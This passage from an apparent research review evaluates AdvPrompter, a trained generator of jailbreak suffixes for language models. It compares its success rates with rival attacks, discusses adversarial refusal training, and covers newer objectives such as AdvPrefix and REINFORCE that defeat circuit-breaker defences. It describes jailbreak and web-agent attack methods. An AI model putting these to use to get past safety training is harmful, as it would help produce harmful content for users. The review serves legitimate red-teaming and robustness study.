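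These examples show that the problem exists, but Di et al. do not measure how common it is. Wang and colleagues' two judges allow a rough estimate. Averaged over the four models, AdvPrompter lost 31% of its successes when GPT-4o replaced the keyword judge. The other four existing attacks lost 25% to 28%, and Wang and colleagues' own attack lost 17%. Keyword matching therefore inflates AdvPrompter's success rate slightly more than those of the other existing attacks, but most of the inflation is common to all five.

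ProAdvPrompter's headline success rates after ten attempts are 99.68% on Llama 2 and 97.12% on Llama 3, measured by a keyword judge on requests used in training. On test requests the rate was 99.04% (103 out of 104) on each model, so the method generalised. With a stricter judge, Llama Guard 2, the training rate on Llama 2 was still 93.59%.

Much of the improvement depends on a fixed template of about 300 tokens that ProAdvPrompter puts around each request and AdvPrompter doesn't use. The template alone almost never worked on Llama 2 or Llama 3, but it succeeded for nearly every request on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B. When Di et al. compared training with and without the template, using the same suffix search, the version with it did consistently better. The results show that AdvPrompter's approach can be made much stronger, but leave open how well AdvPrompter itself would do with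 the same template.

Di et al.'s figures for AdvPrompter on Llama 2 match the original paper's exactly, so they are evidently copied rather than replicated. In their new results on Llama 3, AdvPrompter succeeded on 47.1% of the test requests in ten attempts and 12.5% in one, much better than on Llama 2. The warm start, which had helped greatly on Llama 2, did not change the one-attempt rate on Llama 3 and slightly lowered the ten-attempt rate, to 42.3%. It may help only when the target is so resistant that the generator has almost no successes to learn from.

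*GASP*, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025, rates the readability of AdvPrompter's suffixes as only "medium" and denies that the method is black-box. AdvPrompter does need more than black-box access for training, and Paulus and colleagues themselves call it gray-box. Only a transfer attack with an already trained generator can work from the target's replies alone. The readability rating is more a matter of opinion, but Kumar and colleagues also found that AdvPrompter's suffixes for Llama 2 could look unnatural, which fits the suffixes' relatively high perplexity.

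### Comparing the success rates

The table below gives the success rates of AdvPrompter and the testers' own methods in the outside tests whose attempts and judges are easiest to compare. Two figures in a cell follow the order of the attempts or judges listed in that row.

| Tested by | Target model | Attempts | Judge | AdvPrompter | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 must agree | 4% | 18% |
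| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 must agree | 4% | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Not given in main text | Keywords / GPT-4o | 61% / 38% | 90% / 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-7b | Not given in main text | Keywords / GPT-4o | 73% / 52% | 93% / 79% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7b | Not given in main text | Keywords / GPT-4o | 75% / 54% | 91% / 77% |
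| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca-7b with safety training | Not given in main text | Keywords / GPT-4o | 67% / 46% | 88% / 71% |
| Di et al. | Llama 3 8B | 10 / 1 | Keywords | 47.1% / 12.5% | 99.0% / 85.6% |

Figures from different rows are not a sound basis for ranking attacks. The clearest example is Llama 3, on which three groups tested AdvPrompter. Di et al. found 12.5% or 47.1%, Wang and colleagues found 38% or 61%, and Chu and colleagues, in the comparison of 17 attacks, found 15%. The groups used different requests, and the model would often answer some of Chu and colleagues' questions without any attack.

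Whether two results agree can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Wang and colleagues' keyword scores for AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b both lie between the rates that its creators, Paulus and colleagues, reported for one attempt and for ten. AdvPrompter therefore did much better in Wang and colleagues' tests than in the original ones if they allowed one attempt, but worse if they allowed ten.

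Transfer attack results also vary with the source model. AdvPrompter's reported success on GPT-4o ranges from 4% to 86.5%, and the groups that reported those two figures trained it against different models.

Comparing attacks within one paper avoids most of these problems, but it introduces a conflict of interest. Researchers who propose a new attack need it to beat the existing ones, and the testers' own method wins in every row of the table. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team usually spends months improving its own method and runs the others with default settings. The team is also more likely to look for a bug when its own method scores badly than when a rival's does.

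A method can score much lower as a baseline in another group's paper than it did in its own, as AutoDAN did. Liu and colleagues reported 59% on GPT-3.5 for the simpler version of their attack, transferred from Vicuna. Kumar and colleagues list the same version at 0% on GPT-3.5, a figure they took from an earlier paper on their own line of generators. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 in between, which may account for much of the gap, but someone who read only the later paper would conclude that the attack had never worked. Paulus and colleagues also had an incentive to show rival methods scoring low when they ran GCG and AutoDAN, and their GCG scores were far below those its inventors had reported.

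The summary ratings in these papers are even less reliable than the numbers. Paulus and colleagues rated the success of GCG and AdvPrompter "high", and less than a year later Di et al. rated both "low". The ratings differ partly because Di et al. concentrated on well-defended models, but each rating also suited its paper's argument.

Results that go against the testers' interests deserve more weight. Wang and colleagues found AdvPrompter faster than their own attack, and *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* reports one setting in which AdvPrompter beat the paper's own method. Chu and colleagues were comparing existing attacks, so they had less reason to want AdvPrompter to do badly, but they measured an average success rate of only 34%.

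The newest target in the table is the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are a poor guide to how AdvPrompter would do against the models in use at the end of 2026.

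## ICML 2025 and use in red-teaming and robustness research

AdvPrompter circulated as a preprint for more than a year before Paulus and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICML on 17 July 2025. The paper is on pages 48439 to 48469 of volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Its successor, ProAdvPrompter, had appeared at ICLR earlier that year.

### How the claims changed

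The abstract of the ICML version is more modest than the one from April 2024:

| Subject | April 2024 | ICML 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | "State-of-the-art" on AdvBench | "Highly competitive" on AdvBench and HarmBench |
| Speed | Prompts in seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier searches | Prompts in seconds |
| Access to the target | No need for gradients | No mention |
| Safety training | Makes models more robust and maintains their performance | A "promising strategy" for making models more robust |
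| Meaning of the request | The suffix leaves it unchanged | The suffix leaves it unchanged |

"Highly competitive" fits the 2024 results better than "state-of-the-art" did, since AdvPrompter had led on only some of the six models. By 2025, "state-of-the-art" would also have been hard to defend because ProAdvPrompter had reported a success rate on Llama 2 more than twice as high. The remaining part of the speed claim, that the tool writes prompts in seconds, is accurate once the generator is trained.

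Testing on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, addresses a weakness in the 2024 evaluation, which used AdvBench for both training and test requests. A generator could have done well partly by learning how AdvBench phrases its requests. But Paulus and colleagues give no success rates in the new abstract, and "highly competitive" could mean slightly better or slightly worse than other methods.

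The published paper's comparison table also adds three methods: TAP, which extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once; PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques; and BEAST, a fast search that needs no gradients. These are closer competitors to AdvPrompter than GCG is because they share some of its selling points.

The claim that AdvPrompter preserves a prompt's meaning probably needed revision most, but Paulus and colleagues repeat it unchanged in the plain-language summary that accompanied the poster. The method aims to preserve meaning but often fails. The bullying example in their own 2024 paper shows this, and Di et al. later found similar cases.

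### Training models to refuse AdvPrompter's prompts

A red-teaming tool is more useful to a developer if its output can also help repair the model. Adversarial training attempts this by training a model on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. Paulus and colleagues tried it on Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. For each model, they used the best-performing generator to produce 2,000 adversarial prompts, then trained the model to answer them with refusals.

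They then attacked both models again, allowing one attempt or six. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. The figures below are percentages, and the attack success rates are for AdvBench's 104 validation requests:

| Target model | ASR@6 / ASR@1 before | ASR@6 / ASR@1 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
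|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 81.8 / 43.3 | 3.8 / 0.9 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 93.3 / 58.7 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

On Mistral-7b, the number of requests that succeeded within six attempts fell from 97 to 2, while the MMLU score barely changed. This is a large effect for training that takes few resources and needs no human-written attacks. But the test attacks came from the same generator that had supplied the training prompts, and it had no chance to adapt.

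Paulus and colleagues therefore continued training AdvPrompter against the hardened models. The renewed attack was roughly a third as effective as the attack on the original models. A third of the original models' one-attempt rates in the table would be about 14% for Vicuna-7b and 20% for Mistral-7b, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% for the hardened models before the attacker adapted.

The results for the retrained attacker cover only single attempts, although the same paper argues that success over several attempts matters most in practice. If each attempt on Mistral-7b had an independent 20% chance of success, six attempts would succeed on about 74% of requests (1 − 0.8⁶). The true figure is likely to be lower because some requests would probably fail every time, but it could still be far above the 1.9% in the table.

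The defence would be more useful to a company that keeps its model's output probabilities private, because an outsider could not retrain AdvPrompter directly against the hardened model. The outsider would have to use a transfer attack or a black-box method such as PAIR, neither of which the experiment tested.

It is therefore unclear how the hardened models would cope with unfamiliar attacks. The retrained attacker was new in its details, but it was trained the same way and still wrote readable suffixes. The models may have learned to recognise a harmful request whatever text follows it, which should also help against GCG. They may instead have learned to recognise AdvPrompter's style, which would help much less against gibberish or an elaborate role-play. Testing them with GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

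The experiment also lacks a control that would isolate AdvPrompter's contribution. Paulus and colleagues could have trained a second copy of each model on 2,000 plain harmful requests paired with refusals. If that copy had resisted the attack equally well, the adversarial suffixes would have added little. This is a serious possibility because both models were easy targets, so almost any additional refusal training might have helped. The more resistant Llama2-7b would have been a harder test.

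Another difficulty is that the success rates in this experiment come from the keyword judge, and the training taught the models to produce the phrases that this judge counts as refusals. A model that apologised and then answered the request anyway would be counted as safe. There is no evidence that this happened often, but grading the replies by content would have ruled out this error.

MMLU doesn't measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. A model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry and still refuse to answer a student who asks about household bleach. This is worth checking because the models were trained on thousands of refusals, and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones would test for it better than MMLU does.

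The team later described this work in fairly restrained terms. The ICML poster summary calls the retrained chatbot "noticeably harder to fool", which is a fair description of the result. Amos (2025) is more restrained in the slides *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents*, saying that there "could be much better defenses" and that this one was just easy to explore.

The 2024 paper proposed a more ambitious version, in which AdvPrompter and the target model take turns training against each other until safety training needs little human work. Paulus and colleagues completed only the first round. Their result is encouraging because the attacker did worse the second time, but it doesn't show whether the attacker's success would keep falling over further rounds, or whether the target would become overcautious or lose its resistance to earlier attacks.

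### The problem with a fixed opening phrase

Low attack success rates after safety training are reassuring only if the attacks are strong. Two papers from 2025 argue that many automated attacks are weaker than they could be because they use the wrong objective.

The agreeable opening that GCG, the readable AutoDAN and AdvPrompter all aim for stands in for a harmful answer, which is much harder to score. But the two can come apart, because

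P(harmful answer) = P(opening) · P(harmful answer | opening) + P(other openings) · P(harmful answer | other openings)

An attack of this kind directly raises only P(opening). Suppose one suffix produces the chosen opening 90% of the time, but a harmful answer follows in only 10% of those cases and never follows any other opening. Its true success rate is 9%. Suppose a second suffix produces the chosen opening only 5% of the time, but the model gives a harmful answer in 40% of all cases. The second suffix is more than four times as effective, yet the attack would select the first.

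Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *AdvPrefix*, identify two weaknesses in the usual approach of making a model begin its answer with a fixed opening. The approach gives little control over what follows the opening, so the answer may be incomplete or unrealistic. A given model may also be unlikely to produce that exact wording, which makes the search harder than necessary. Their alternative chooses openings for each model, favouring those that the model is likely to produce and that tend to lead to a full answer. Using these openings in GCG raised its success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% on a measure they call nuanced attack success.

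They conclude that safety training had failed to generalise to new response openings. Llama-3 had looked fairly resistant because the attack kept trying to elicit an opening that the model was good at avoiding.

*AdvPrefix* shares three of its five authors, Amos, Yuandong Tian and Chuan Guo, with AdvPrompter, and its first author, Sicheng Zhu, had led the work on the readable AutoDAN. These four were therefore criticising an assumption behind their own earlier attacks, which makes the criticism more credible, although they also had a replacement to promote. Amos writes in his slides that a hard-coded target phrase "can only go so far", because the attack relies on the model to continue in a useful way.

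In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) make a similar case and add a statistical objection. A language model has a probability distribution over many possible replies to a prompt, and an attack that aims at a single opening ignores nearly all of them. Their method instead optimises over the model's possible replies and takes their meaning into account. It is named after REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score.

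This objective doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3. It also raised the success rate from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The defence had not changed, so the original 2% mostly reflected a weak attack. Geisler and colleagues warn that such low figures can lead researchers to grossly overestimate robustness.

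Their warning applies to AdvPrompter both as an attack and as a test of safety training. The attack may have done worse on resistant models such as Llama2-7b than it would have with a better objective. In the safety training test, its 1.9% success rate on the hardened Mistral-7b is worryingly close to the 2% for circuit breakers. The main gains in both papers are for other attacks, mostly GCG, so they can't be used to estimate how much AdvPrompter would improve. But they show that a near-zero success rate under a fixed-opening attack is weak evidence of safety.

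### Use by other researchers

Paulus and colleagues released AdvPrompter's code so that companies and researchers could test their own systems. Most of the easily traced outside use has been in research, usually as a baseline for a newer attack or as one of many methods in a comparison.

AdvPrompter is also included in AISafetyLab, an open-source framework that brings together attacks, defences and judges so that researchers can run them under common conditions. AISafetyLab's developers tested 50 AdvPrompter prompts on Vicuna-7B, both without a defence and with SafeDecoding, which steers the model towards safer wording as it writes its reply. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each response was unsafe.

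Stanford's AIMS lab includes this test in its database of AI measurements and provides the judgment on every response, not just an average. Researchers can therefore check whether the prompts a defence blocks are the same ones that fail without it, or look for errors by the judge. The test has only 50 prompts, so the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points either way, and only a large effect from SafeDecoding would stand out. The test also uses one of the easier targets from the original paper, so it provides little evidence about stronger models.

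A trained generator can also assist other attacks. In the 2024 paper, Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to suggest candidates for the readable AutoDAN's search. On 20 requests to Vicuna-7b, the combination was about ten times faster than AutoDAN alone and succeeded at least about as often. A red team that already has a trained generator can use the combination as a compromise between AdvPrompter's speed and the higher success rate of searching separately for each request.

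The broader idea of training a model to write attacks has spread beyond chatbots. *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), another ICML poster, trains an adversarial prompter to test web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites for a user. A successful attack could make such an agent take a harmful action, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only produces text. AdvAgent achieved high success rates against GPT-4-based agents across a range of web tasks, and existing prompt-based defences gave only limited protection.

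Unlike AdvPrompter, AdvAgent learns through reinforcement learning and needs only black-box feedback from the agent. Reinforcement learning had failed for Paulus and colleagues, so *AdvAgent* is evidence that the approach can work for a trained prompter in a different setting. Other researchers had used one language model to red-team another as early as 2022, so the resemblance doesn't establish that Xu and colleagues took the idea from AdvPrompter.

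Paper Digest, a website that ranks research papers, placed AdvPrompter 13th among the most influential papers of ICML 2025 in its March 2026 edition. That is a high position at a conference that accepted more than 3,000 papers, but the listing gives no citation count. AdvPrompter also had a head start because it had been online since April 2024, much longer than many other papers at the conference.

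A citation count would mix different kinds of use. Some papers only list AdvPrompter among methods that train a model to write attacks, which doesn't show that the researchers found it useful. At least six outside groups ran it in experiments. Four did so in papers promoting an attack of their own: *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* and the papers by Di et al., Kumar et al. and Wang et al. The other two, AISafetyLab's developers and Chu et al., used it to compare defences, which is closer to the purpose that Paulus et al. had in mind.
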